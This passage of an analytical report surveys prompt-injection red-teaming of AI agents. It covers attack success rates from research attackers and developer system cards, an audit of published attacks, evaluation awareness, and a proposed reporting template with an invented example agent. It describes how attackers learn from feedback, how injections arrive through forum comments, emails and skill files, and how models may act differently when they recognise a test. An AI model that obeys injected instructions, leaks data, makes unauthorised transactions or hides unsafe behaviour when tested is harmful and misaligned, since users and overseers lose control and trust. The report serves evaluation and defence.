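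With feedback and the expected tasks, ConArtist reached an attack success rate of 32.12% on Qwen3.5-Plus. The rate was 3.65% when Rong and colleagues changed the goal of the user's task and 2.78% when they reassigned tasks at random. If they used all 576 of their tool-based cases, these rates represent 21 and 16 successes. Handwritten multi-step attacks in the same benchmark succeeded in 2.1% to 5.6% of cases, depending on the model, so the learned strategies seem to have lost nearly all their advantage.

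It is hard to tell why, because the attacker lost both its feedback and its knowledge of the task. SIR's principles worked in a single attempt without new feedback, which suggests that knowing the task matters a great deal. But the two methods and their victim agents differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

### Recording why an attack worked

When a strategy fails on a new agent, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or the attack may have been a poor match for the case. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to tell these apart in *Agent Hacks Agents* by storing "vulnerability concepts", which record why an attack succeeds, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would disprove the explanation. One concept, for example, is that an agent may accept a claim of ownership in place of proper authorisation. Evidence that the agent checks ownership would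 count against it.

Their system, AHA, commits to an explanation before it writes an attack, so that it can't invent a reason for a success afterwards. It then runs the attack, and a language model decides whether the record confirms the explanation, refutes it or leaves the matter open. With c confirmations in n conclusive tests, AHA keeps a concept if:

c ≥ 3 and (c + 1) / (n + 2) ≥ 0.6

At least one of the confirmed tests must also be a successful attack. Three confirmations and one refutation give a score of 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. A second refutation lowers the score to 4/7, or 0.57, and the concept fails.

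Mao and colleagues ran AHA on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with three models in each and three benchmarks. AHA found 117 concepts, which the researchers then froze before allowing one attack on each unseen case. The average attack success rate was 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best of five methods that reuse other material, such as successful prompts or attack programs.

Two details make this lead less impressive. First, the attacks published with the three benchmarks, run unchanged, average 37.0% by the same calculation, which is higher than all five rival methods. Second, AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for its research, while its rivals mostly used Qwen-3.7-Max. When AHA also used Qwen, in a comparison with four of the five rivals against a DeepSeek model, it tied with the best of them on one benchmark and led by one point on another and 11 on the third.

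The next experiments changed the victim model, the harness or the benchmark:

| Change | ASR with reused concepts | ASR with concepts found in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Another victim model | 88% of the native rate, on average | 71% to 86% |
| From Claude Code to Codex | 37.7% | 43.9% |
| From Codex to Claude Code | 40.8% | 50.0% |
| Another benchmark | 7.7% to 53.7% | Varied by benchmark |

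Results varied widely around the 88% average. Concepts from DeepSeek succeeded in 87% of cases on a MiniMax model, compared with 76% for MiniMax's own concepts. Concepts from MiniMax succeeded in only 43% of cases on a Kimi model, compared with 71% for Kimi's own. Across harnesses, concepts had a modest advantage over fixed text. The benchmarks' published attacks averaged 41.5% success on Claude Code, slightly above concepts from Codex, and 32.4% on Codex, somewhat below concepts from Claude Code.

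Success during discovery was also a poor predictor of success on unseen cases. In one setting, Mao and colleagues removed the part of AHA that periodically audits its concepts. The success rate during discovery fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the rate on unseen cases fell by 17.8 points.

None of these agents operated a graphical interface, and in the benchmark with the highest success rates, the attacker is the user. Success rates were much lower in the benchmark devoted to indirect injection, at 25% on Claude Code and 20% on Codex. Concepts from elsewhere reached only 7.7% on that benchmark.

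### Search procedures and trained attackers

Hofer and colleagues also tested Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search procedure that needs no access to the victim's weights. An attacking model writes several drafts, another model scores the agent's response to each, and TAP keeps the most promising drafts for revision. TAP had an ASR of 45.2% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. On GPT-5, TAP reached 4.7%, while the GCG strings carried over from open models stayed below 1%.

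TAP could adapt to GPT-5 because it searched again, and it found different attacks. Text that claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its task often worked on Qwen at the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored it. The attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 fitted in with the user's task. A tester who reused only the strategy from Qwen would probably have missed them.

An ASR of 4.7% also does not measure how many different cases a search can break. Hofer and colleagues ran four separate searches and tested each result six times. On GPT-5, TAP broke 30% of the task pairs at least once when it tuned its text to many tasks together, compared with about 14% when it tuned the text to one task at a time. The ASR was almost the same for both methods.

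The same procedure can give very different results when a different model writes the attacks. When GPT-5 wrote them, text tuned to many tasks had an attack success rate of 45.2% on Qwen and 4.7% on GPT-5. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the rates were 10.7% and 0.4%. A tester who used only GPT-5-mini might have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune. Even when GPT-5 wrote the attacks, none of these texts worked on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which were not used in the search.

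A procedure can also fail on a new agent for practical reasons. Hofer and colleagues could not test TAP on Gemma3-4B because the software serving the model had no suitable format for tool calls. Attacking models sometimes refused to help. Of the runs in which GPT-5-mini found no successful attack, 37% initially ended with an empty draft. Changes to its instructions and scoring reduced this to 2%, though more of the remaining drafts contained a written refusal.

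A trained attack model applies what it learned in training when it searches for attacks on a new agent. GPT-Red found successful attacks in scenarios and harnesses that it had not trained on, and it manipulated the vending-machine agent after practising on a simulation. The evidence about new victim models is less clear, because OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of earlier models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.1, which GPT-Red broke in 84% of the competition scenarios, may have been one of them.

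GPT-Red had not faced GPT-5.6 before, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low attack success rate comes from a hard test of transfer. OpenAI also trained a series of increasingly strong attackers over the six months before GPT-Red, and has used them on each production model since GPT-5.2. A trained attacker may therefore need regular retraining to remain a demanding test.

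### Saban's audit of published attacks

Saban tested in June 2026 whether published attacks still worked on current models. The main experiment has 793 runs, but 564 of them are short reading tasks on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. About 6% to 7% of the attacks in those runs succeeded, nearly all by making the agent stop early. These successes show that the test could detect a working attack.

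The main result, no successful attacks in 140 multi-step runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, seems to include four runs with no attack planted. Leaving them out would raise the upper end of the 95% confidence interval only from 2.6% to 2.7%. The evidence about published techniques is more limited, coming from 40 runs that tested ten handwritten imitations on two user tasks and two models. GPT-5.4 never finished one of those tasks, so the agent completed the user's task in only 28 of the 40 runs. For 28 runs without a successful attack, the interval extends to about 12%.

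The same models did much worse as coding agents that loaded malicious skill files, which are files of instructions for the agent. The best attack on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 40 runs, but the other two failed in all 80 of theirs. On GPT-5.4, the best of six attacks succeeded in 79 of 100 runs, and the six averaged 67%.

Saban concludes that safety training has protected these models more in the browser than elsewhere. The results support this, but the two tests differ in their tasks and attacker goals as well as in where the attack appears, and a language model judged the coding runs. A user has also chosen to load a skill file, which gives the agent more reason to follow it than a stranger's text on a web page. Saban replies that both tests involve an honest user and a hostile third party, which makes the comparison relevant but doesn't remove the other differences.

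In a smaller experiment, however, some of the old attack text still diverted the two newer models. Saban ran the public pages of VPI-Bench on them. The agents started to pursue the attacker's goal in 1 of 30 pop-up cases, but in 5 of 20 cases with planted emails or chat messages (25%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 47%). Most of these attempts went no further than a login page.

The audit also covers six papers on attacks against computer-use agents. For each, Saban checked whether the model attacked in the headline result was still available to developers in April 2026, and whether the researchers had released their attack strings or attack model. By Saban's count, four of the six attacked a model that has since been retired and did not release their strings, so nobody can repeat their results exactly. The four are WASP, RedTeamCUA, MUZZLE and TRAP, a benchmark that uses persuasion to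 redirect web agents.

This count is too harsh. In Saban's own table, WASP is the only one of the four papers whose target is unavailable, and the other three have a mixture of available and retired models. The complaint about secret strings also doesn't fit WASP or RedTeamCUA well, since both use fixed, handwritten text. Other researchers have since run both, with Xiong and colleagues using RedTeamCUA's template as a baseline and Syros and colleagues using WASP's. The retired models are the more serious obstacle, because even a complete set of attack strings can't reproduce a result on a model that nobody can run. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target in two of the papers, but Anthropic withdrew it first.

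### Whether reinforcement learning explains the gap

Saban puts the success rates in these six papers at 42% to 98%, compared with 0% in the browser tests, although one of the papers, TRAP, averaged only 25%. Saban attributes most of this gap to reinforcement learning, arguing that a trained attacker finds strange wording that safety training does not cover, while handwritten attacks resemble the examples that models have learned to reject.

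This explanation fits the papers poorly, because only RL-Hammer trained its attacker with reinforcement learning. WASP and RedTeamCUA used handwritten text, and MUZZLE uses a language model that was not trained to attack. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the targets were older. Saban cites an internal Anthropic test of browser injections in which the attack success rate fell from 49.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.3% on Sonnet 4.6.

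Saban tried to test the explanation with the small search that added random strings to handwritten attacks. The search failed in all 100 runs, which cost about $10 in total. But the experiment can't test the conclusion, because Saban treats either outcome as support for it. A success would have shown that unusual wording helps, and the failure supposedly shows that even a simple form of reinforcement learning isn't enough.

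The search was also tiny, and its all-or-nothing score couldn't distinguish near misses from other failures. Hofer and colleagues ran a random version of GCG on Qwen3-4B, using a graded score and up to 204,800 candidates per search. This version did about as well as the one guided by the model's weights. Saban acknowledges that the small search doesn't establish an upper limit on what a fully trained attacker could achieve.

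Strange wording doesn't seem to be the deciding factor either. GCG produces the strangest text of any method here, but it succeeded about half as often as TAP's readable attacks on Qwen, and its strings almost never worked on GPT-5. GPT-Red learned through reinforcement learning, but the examples OpenAI published are mostly readable.

SIR provides the strongest evidence for another explanation, that attacks succeed because the attacker learns from failed attempts. Its attacking model, Grok-4.3, had no special training and wrote plausible forum comments. It succeeded in about a quarter of cases against Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both newer than the models Saban tested, and far less often without feedback. On new tasks, using lessons from earlier failures raised the success rate against Gemini from 6% to 26% with one attempt per case, so extra attempts can't explain the gain.

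These results show that an attacker can break recent models without reinforcement learning, and they suggest that feedback accounts for much of SIR's success. SIR might still have failed on Saban's cases, because the victim models and tasks were different. SIR's agents had to follow technical advice from a forum and run commands, so a planted command fit the task. Saban's agents mostly filled in forms, replied to messages or used a shop or bank, where an unrelated instruction stands out more.

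Reinforcement learning may still improve an attacker beyond what feedback alone does. In OpenAI's tests with text tools, GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5, which had no attack training but could also query the defender. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the two effects on a graphical agent. Researchers would need to give a trained and an untrained attacker the same victim, cases and number of attempts, and run each with and without feedback.

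## What developers test before release and what is found afterwards

Developers publish most of their red-teaming results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. A card can describe attacks on an agent before outsiders have access to it, but the developer decides which tests to run and which figures to publish.

In spring 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection results published by four developers and found large differences. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered text tools, coding, computer use and browsers, and showed how attack success rates grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks that arrived through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta had results only for the text-tool tasks in AgentDojo.

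According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has since dropped the connectors test because recent models nearly always pass it. OpenAI now uses attacks from GPT-Red and a benchmark from Gray Swan, which ran the public competition. Google DeepMind has also run an adaptive injection test on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The table gives some of the main results from 2026. "Saved" attacks are fixed texts from earlier red-teaming. The safeguards column refers to checks designed to catch injections.

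| Model | Surface | Attacks | Attempts | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Computer use | Adaptive | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Adaptive | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Adaptive | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Computer use | Saved | 15 | Off | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Coding, text tools and computer use combined | Saved | 15 | On | 8.5% |
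| GPT-6 Astra | Third-party content | GPT-Red | 1 | Not stated | 0.21% |

Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the environment, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's card. In a coding environment, the model resisted every attack, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. In computer use, the attack success rates were 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages probably come from a very small test, since they match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If there were only 14 scenarios, the 95% Wilson intervals would be about 52% to 92% without safeguards and 33% to 79% with them, and the apparent benefit of the safeguards would come from just three scenarios.

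### What the Gray Swan benchmark measures

Anthropic and OpenAI report results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its public competitions, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. In September 2026 the benchmark had about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that Gray Swan removed duplicates and chose attacks that had worked on many models. The 37 scenarios cover coding, text tools and computer use.

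Fable 5.1 had an overall attack success rate of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for text tools, so the overall figure understates the risk for someone who runs Fable 5.1 on a desktop. If every scenario has equal weight, computer use accounts for at most about a quarter of them (1.0 / 4.1 = 24%).

OpenAI's text gives only combined attack success rates, which were 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If computer use again made up a quarter of the scenarios, Astra's rate for computer use could be as high as 34%, which would happen if every successful attack came from those scenarios.

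The two companies also used different settings. Anthropic switched off its injection checks but kept the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic's card lists Gemini 3.7 Flash as the most robust model from another developer, with an attack success rate of 9.2%. Astra's rate was lower, at 8.5%, so Anthropic evidently left it out of the comparison.

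Low rates like these depend on very few successes, with only five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeding in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate of a single attempt would be about 0.02% to 0.16%, a sevenfold range.

A more serious limitation is that nobody wrote these attacks for the model under test. Anthropic reports only on models that were not targets in the competitions, because entrants tailor their attacks to the target models, which makes those models look worse. Excluding the targeted models makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the score measures how well old attacks transfer to a new model. Real attackers can start writing attacks for that model as soon as it is released.

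### How results change with the attacks

Adding new attacks to the benchmark raised the measured attack success rates of models already on sale. In July 2026, the news site The Decoder reported success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results, and the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Anthropic had also changed how it handled blocked requests during the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

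Anthropic's coding tests show a much larger effect. The tests use Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and advice from human testers. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning. The last column gives the results with added probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

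| Model | Older Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than both Fable models against the older attacker but more vulnerable than both against the stronger one. Even with probes, the stronger Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and in all 40 on Opus 5.

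Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test. Shade trained on the test scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair reason not to read 90.9% as the danger to an ordinary user. The point about detection is weaker when one attack reaches many people, as in the card's example of a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the agent reading each inbox had an independent 0.07% chance of obeying the email, roughly Fable 5.1's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance that at least one would obey is about 50%.

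Anthropic's browser results also depend on the attacks used. In its February 2026 test, the attack success rate fell from about 49% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 1% on Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic launched an updated browser extension, it described its internal attacker as one that tries and combines techniques already known to be effective, with 100 attempts in each environment. If the February test used the same attacker, the fall shows that Sonnet 4.6 resists combinations of known techniques in a browser much better than Sonnet 4.5 did. It is weak evidence of resistance on other surfaces. In computer-use environments, with every safeguard on, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% when the attacker could keep trying.

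Later browser figures don't continue the trend. VentureBeat's spring comparison put the attack success rate for Anthropic's browser agent at 31% before safeguards engaged. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios, though The Decoder describes this result as applying in Anthropic's own software. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and found that they still succeeded against newer models when those models had no additional safeguards. The rise to 31% and the fall to zero probably reflect changes in the attacks and safeguards as well as in the models.

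### When one safeguard weakens another

The September card also revealed a problem that testing the model alone would have missed. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity work, the service can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic first included this fallback in its injection tests in September.

A safeguard against misuse exposed users to injections by redirecting requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, a more vulnerable model. In the test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were among those.

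The results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks the classifier diverted, since those may have included the most effective ones. Diversion is a smaller problem outside coding. On the Gray Swan benchmark, fewer than 10% of computer-use runs fell back to Opus 4.8, and the fallback did not raise the overall attack success rate. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

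Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep these classifiers on too, as a security measure for its more capable models. This brings the results closer to what a customer experiences, but makes it harder to tell whether the new model, the old one or a classifier stopped an attack.

### What one injection score leaves out

In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a rate of 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the improvement was only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

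The number of attempts explains some of the difference between 0.21% and 8.5%, but not all of it. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed only about 3.1% of the time. A likely reason for the rest is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, the attacker in one test, but not against the people whose attacks make up the other.

Another OpenAI test shows that a model with a good injection score can still do badly in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task but no internet connection, and left a simulated message board in the browser's stored files. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs, although it had resisted 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed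 the harmful instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

OpenAI also tests for harm that agents can cause without an attacker. It gives agents tasks in email, messaging, sales and other workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task has a safe solution. Some runs include a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model should stop and ask the user for approval. Customers get this policy by default.

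| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol greatly but Astra only slightly, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. These rates come from difficult tasks without a planted attack, so they can't be added to the injection scores. An agent that leaks data in 4.5% of such tasks still needs attention, even if it resists nearly every injection.

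Anthropic also tests whether an agent will help a malicious user. Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 96 of 112 harmful computer-use tasks (85.71%). Opus 5 refused 105 (93.75%), although injection attacks succeeded against it more often on the Gray Swan benchmark. A model that resists injections better can therefore still refuse fewer harmful requests.

### What outside testers add

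Government institutes, contracted firms and independent researchers can test an agent with methods that its developer hasn't trained against. In CAISI's January 2025 test, for example, new attacks did far better than existing ones. The two institutes contribute to developers' current injection results mostly through the Gray Swan benchmark.

Gray Swan now supplies tests to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives readers a shared benchmark that the developers' own tests don't provide. But both companies may miss the same attacks if Gray Swan's entrants or tools don't find them. Contracted testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that some runs on Claude 5 models, labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards, had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected this in September.

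A bug bounty pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. One of Anthropic's system cards lists a live bug bounty across several surfaces among its tests of adaptive attackers. Payment gives people a reason to look for new attacks instead of repeating known ones. However, a bounty with no successful reports is hard to interpret unless the developer says how many people took part and how long they spent.

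Some outside testing covers risks other than hijacking. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November model, lists the UK AI Security Institute's tests separately from prompt injection in its table of contents, alongside topics such as honesty and escapes from test environments. A mention of the institute in a system card is therefore not enough to show that the institute tried to hijack the agent.

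### What researchers find after release

Once a model is on sale, researchers can attack it without the developer's help. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts on the July version of the Gray Swan benchmark. Against the same model, Xiong and colleagues' SIR method succeeded in 24% of its forum cases within 10 attempts.

Forum comments are an obvious place for an attacker to write, and a pre-release test could have covered them. The main difference is that SIR learned from the victim agent's responses, while the Gray Swan attacks were fixed. The scenarios also differed, so we can't conclude that SIR is four times as effective.

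ConArtist also succeeded in a few cases against Claude Sonnet 5.5, despite Anthropic's screenshot checks. A test with saved attacks could not have reproduced this result, because ConArtist changes its content while the agent is working. Developers could test against such an attacker before release, but they would first have to decide that the threat is realistic.

An older example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), EchoLeak allowed an indirect injection to steal data without any action by the user. The attack fits the usual threat model, since data theft through third-party content is one of the harms in the Gray Swan benchmark. But whether stolen data can leave a product also depends on the software around the model. To find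 such a flaw before release, testers need the finished product, including its connections to other services.

Other weaknesses are outside the scope of injection tests. For example, a benchmark that changes only the text on a web page can't reveal a fault in a browser extension's permissions or in the way a harness stores passwords. Finding those faults requires ordinary software security testing.

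### Products change after the test

A system card describes particular versions of a model and its safeguards. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and added information about two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. A week later it added dots, which it describes as always-on agents built to handle everything. Dots use Astra, so Astra's injection results are relevant to them. But an always-on agent will probably read more untrusted content than one a person starts for a single task, and its user is less likely to be present when it needs approval.

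The related models can also be much less robust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) accompanied an update to those models on October 7, less than three weeks after they first appeared in the Astra card. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in OpenAI's test. The other 2.87% succeeded, nearly 14 times Astra's rate.

Changes to the harness can make an agent safer as well. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode combines injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, including when the agent controls a browser, so an attack has to get past both. Earlier test results no longer describe the default product, and results for the new default don't apply to customers who choose another mode.

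OpenAI warns that the comparison figures its system cards give for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch. To judge how much a new release has improved on an old one, a reader therefore needs to check which version of the old model OpenAI tested.

### Models may recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses at high reasoning effort. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in the system card, OpenAI acknowledges more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra.

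These measurements probably miss some cases. OpenAI looks for a related behaviour, which it calls verbalised metagaming, by checking whether the model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or monitored. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

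Recognition could make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises a share q of the tests and resists every attack in those, while attacks succeed at rate r in the rest:

Measured ASR = (1 − q) × r, so r = measured ASR / (1 − q)

With q at 41.1%, a measured ASR of 8.5% would mean that attacks succeed 14.4% of the time when the model doesn't recognise the test. With q at 95%, a measured ASR of 1% would mean that they succeed 20% of the time in those cases. Apollo's figure doesn't come from an injection benchmark, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly the error could grow.

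Recognizing a test could also make an agent behave worse. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may see no harm in deleting a file, and the test would then overstate the danger. Something similar happened in Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, when Claude models explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems.

In injection tests, it is especially hard to tell whether an agent resisted an attack because it is secure or because it recognized the test. An agent should be suspicious when a forum comment tells it to delete a folder. If it refuses because the comment looks like an attack, it will probably refuse on a real forum too, but if it refuses because the forum looks like a copy on a tester's server, the same comment may work on the real site. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, and the agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it refused.

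## What a pre-release evaluation should report

Before releasing an agent, a developer has to decide whether it is ready, which permissions it should have and which safeguards to require. Customers and regulators later make similar decisions. An evaluation report should include anything that could change these decisions, and the table lists a mistake that each item prevents.

| Item | Wrong conclusion a reader could draw without it |
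|---|---|
| Exact model and harness version, including any fallback model | The result applies to the product on sale |
| Threat model | An agent that withstood one anonymous comment would withstand an attacker who revises it |
| Surfaces tested and untested | The untested surfaces are safe |
| Success rule | Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable, when one counts attempts and the other counts completed attacks |
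| ASR at several attack budgets, with intervals | A low rate on the first attempt will hold against a persistent attacker |
| User tasks completed, with and without attacks | An agent that stops working is secure |
| Type of attacker and its access to the agent | A weak attacker's failure shows that the agent is strong |
| Total cost | The search was thorough, when the money had run out |
| Results with and without safeguards | The model resists by itself, so a customer can switch the checks off |
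| Severity of each harm | Two agents with the same ASR are equally dangerous |
| Retest triggers | The result still holds after the product changes |

Some of these items take only a line to report. Saban recommends naming the exact model version and giving a separate ASR for each surface, because the percentage of injections a model resists has no clear meaning unless readers know where the injections appeared.

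The threat model needs a longer description, which should include whether the test conditions favour the attacker. In the AutoPI tests by Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker knows the user's task and reads a record of each run, but never sees the system prompt or hidden reasoning. They call these conditions deliberately permissive, and warn that their success rates are neither an estimate of everyday risk nor an upper bound on what other attackers could achieve. Dziemian and colleagues describe their competition in similar detail, but call its results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn. That claim is too strong, because entrants were still finding new attacks at a steady rate when the competition ended, and a more skilled group might have succeeded more often.

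Reporting each case's results over several runs is also useful. A developer can fix an agent that always fails on the same few tasks, or keep it away from them, but can do neither if the failures vary from run to run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on a study of 14 models with five runs per task, makes this point about ordinary tasks, but it applies equally to attacks.

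An evaluation should report the GPU time used per attempt, including any spent training the attacker. With training included, one AutoPI attempt used 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three other methods.

### A model report

The report below describes Larkspur, an imaginary agent for office work. **Every name and number in it is invented.**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
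| Agent | Larkspur model of November 4, harness 3.2, no fallback model |
| Permissions | Browser, email, shared files, terminal |
| Safeguards | Injection classifier; user approval for payments and outgoing files |
| Threat model | An outsider who knows the user's task writes one email, forum comment or shared document |
| Attacker | An untrained language model that reads the full run and revises its text after each failure |
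| Not tested | Pop-ups, chat messages, phones, long-term memory, malicious users |
| Cases | 200, chosen because the attack suits the user's task |
| Success rule | A script confirms the attacker's goal, whether or not the user's task succeeds |
| User tasks completed | 86% without attacks; under attack, 84% with safeguards off and 78% with them on |
| Cost | About 16,700 runs at $2 each ($33,400), plus 250 hours of staff time |
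| Retest if | The model, harness, safeguards or permissions change; an outsider reports a working attack; six months pass |

The next table gives the share of cases broken within each number of attempts, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets.

| Attempts per case | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% (3–10) | 1% (0.3–3.6) |
| 10 | 22% (17–28) | 5% (3–9) |
| 50 | 35% (29–42) | 8% (5–13) |

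The last table divides the results for 50 attempts with safeguards on by type of harm.

| Harm | Cases broken | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A changed setting or an unwanted post, which the user can reverse | 2 of 80 | 2.5% (1–9) |
| A private file sent to a stranger | 3 of 60 | 5% (2–14) |
| The attacker's program run in the terminal | 11 of 60 | 18% (11–30) |

### Two decisions from one report

Suppose two managers at Larkspur's developer read this report. One wants to sell the agent to companies whose employees watch it work and mostly open documents from colleagues. In 11 of the 16 broken cases, the attack used the terminal, which these employees rarely need, so the manager decides to release Larkspur with the terminal removed and the safeguards locked on. Among the other 140 cases, only 5 broke within 50 attempts (3.6%, interval 1.5% to 8%), and an employee might notice some of those attacks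 in time.

The other manager wants to offer a consumer version that answers email overnight. A stranger could send the same message to 100,000 inboxes. If the 1% rate for a single attempt applied there, about 1,000 agents would follow the message's instructions, with the interval giving a range of 300 to 3,600. The users would be asleep and unable to answer a request for approval. This manager postpones the release.

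Both decisions are open to criticism. Nobody has tested Larkspur without a terminal, and an attacker who loses that route may find another, so the change meets the report's own conditions for a retest. The second manager's estimate of the number of victims is probably too high, because it applies a rate from high-risk cases to ordinary inboxes, and each attack in the test was written for a known task. The managers can debate these points only because the report gives separate results for different harms and attack budgets. If it had given only a headline figure of 1%, neither manager would have seen the weakness in the terminal.

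### Pass thresholds when attackers can retry

Whether an agent passes a simple release rule, such as an ASR below 5%, depends on the number of attempts per case and the strength of the attacker. Larkspur's ASR is below 5% with one attempt per case, exactly 5% with 10 and above 5% with 50. The rule also rewards developers who test with weak attackers. In Anthropic's coding tests without added probes, Claude Opus 5 would have passed against the older version of Shade and failed against the stronger one.

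The right number of attempts depends on whom the attacker is trying to reach. Someone who targets one person and can keep trying is best represented by ASR@k, the share of cases broken within k attempts. For someone who sends one message to many people, the important figure is the average success rate of a single attempt:

Expected victims = agents reached × average chance of success

This holds even if some agents are much easier to break than others. A release rule could therefore miss a mass attack if it uses only ASR@k, or a targeted attack if it uses only first attempts.

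Very strict limits are hard to verify by testing. Suppose a developer wants less than a 10% chance that any of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed. The success rate p for a single attempt must satisfy:

p < 1 − 0.9^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0105%

Bringing the upper end of a 95% confidence interval down to this level would take about 35,000 runs without a successful attack, or $175,000 at $5 a run. Restrictions in the harness are often a cheaper way to reduce the risk. For example, an agent without a terminal can't run an attacker's program there, however persuasive the planted text is.

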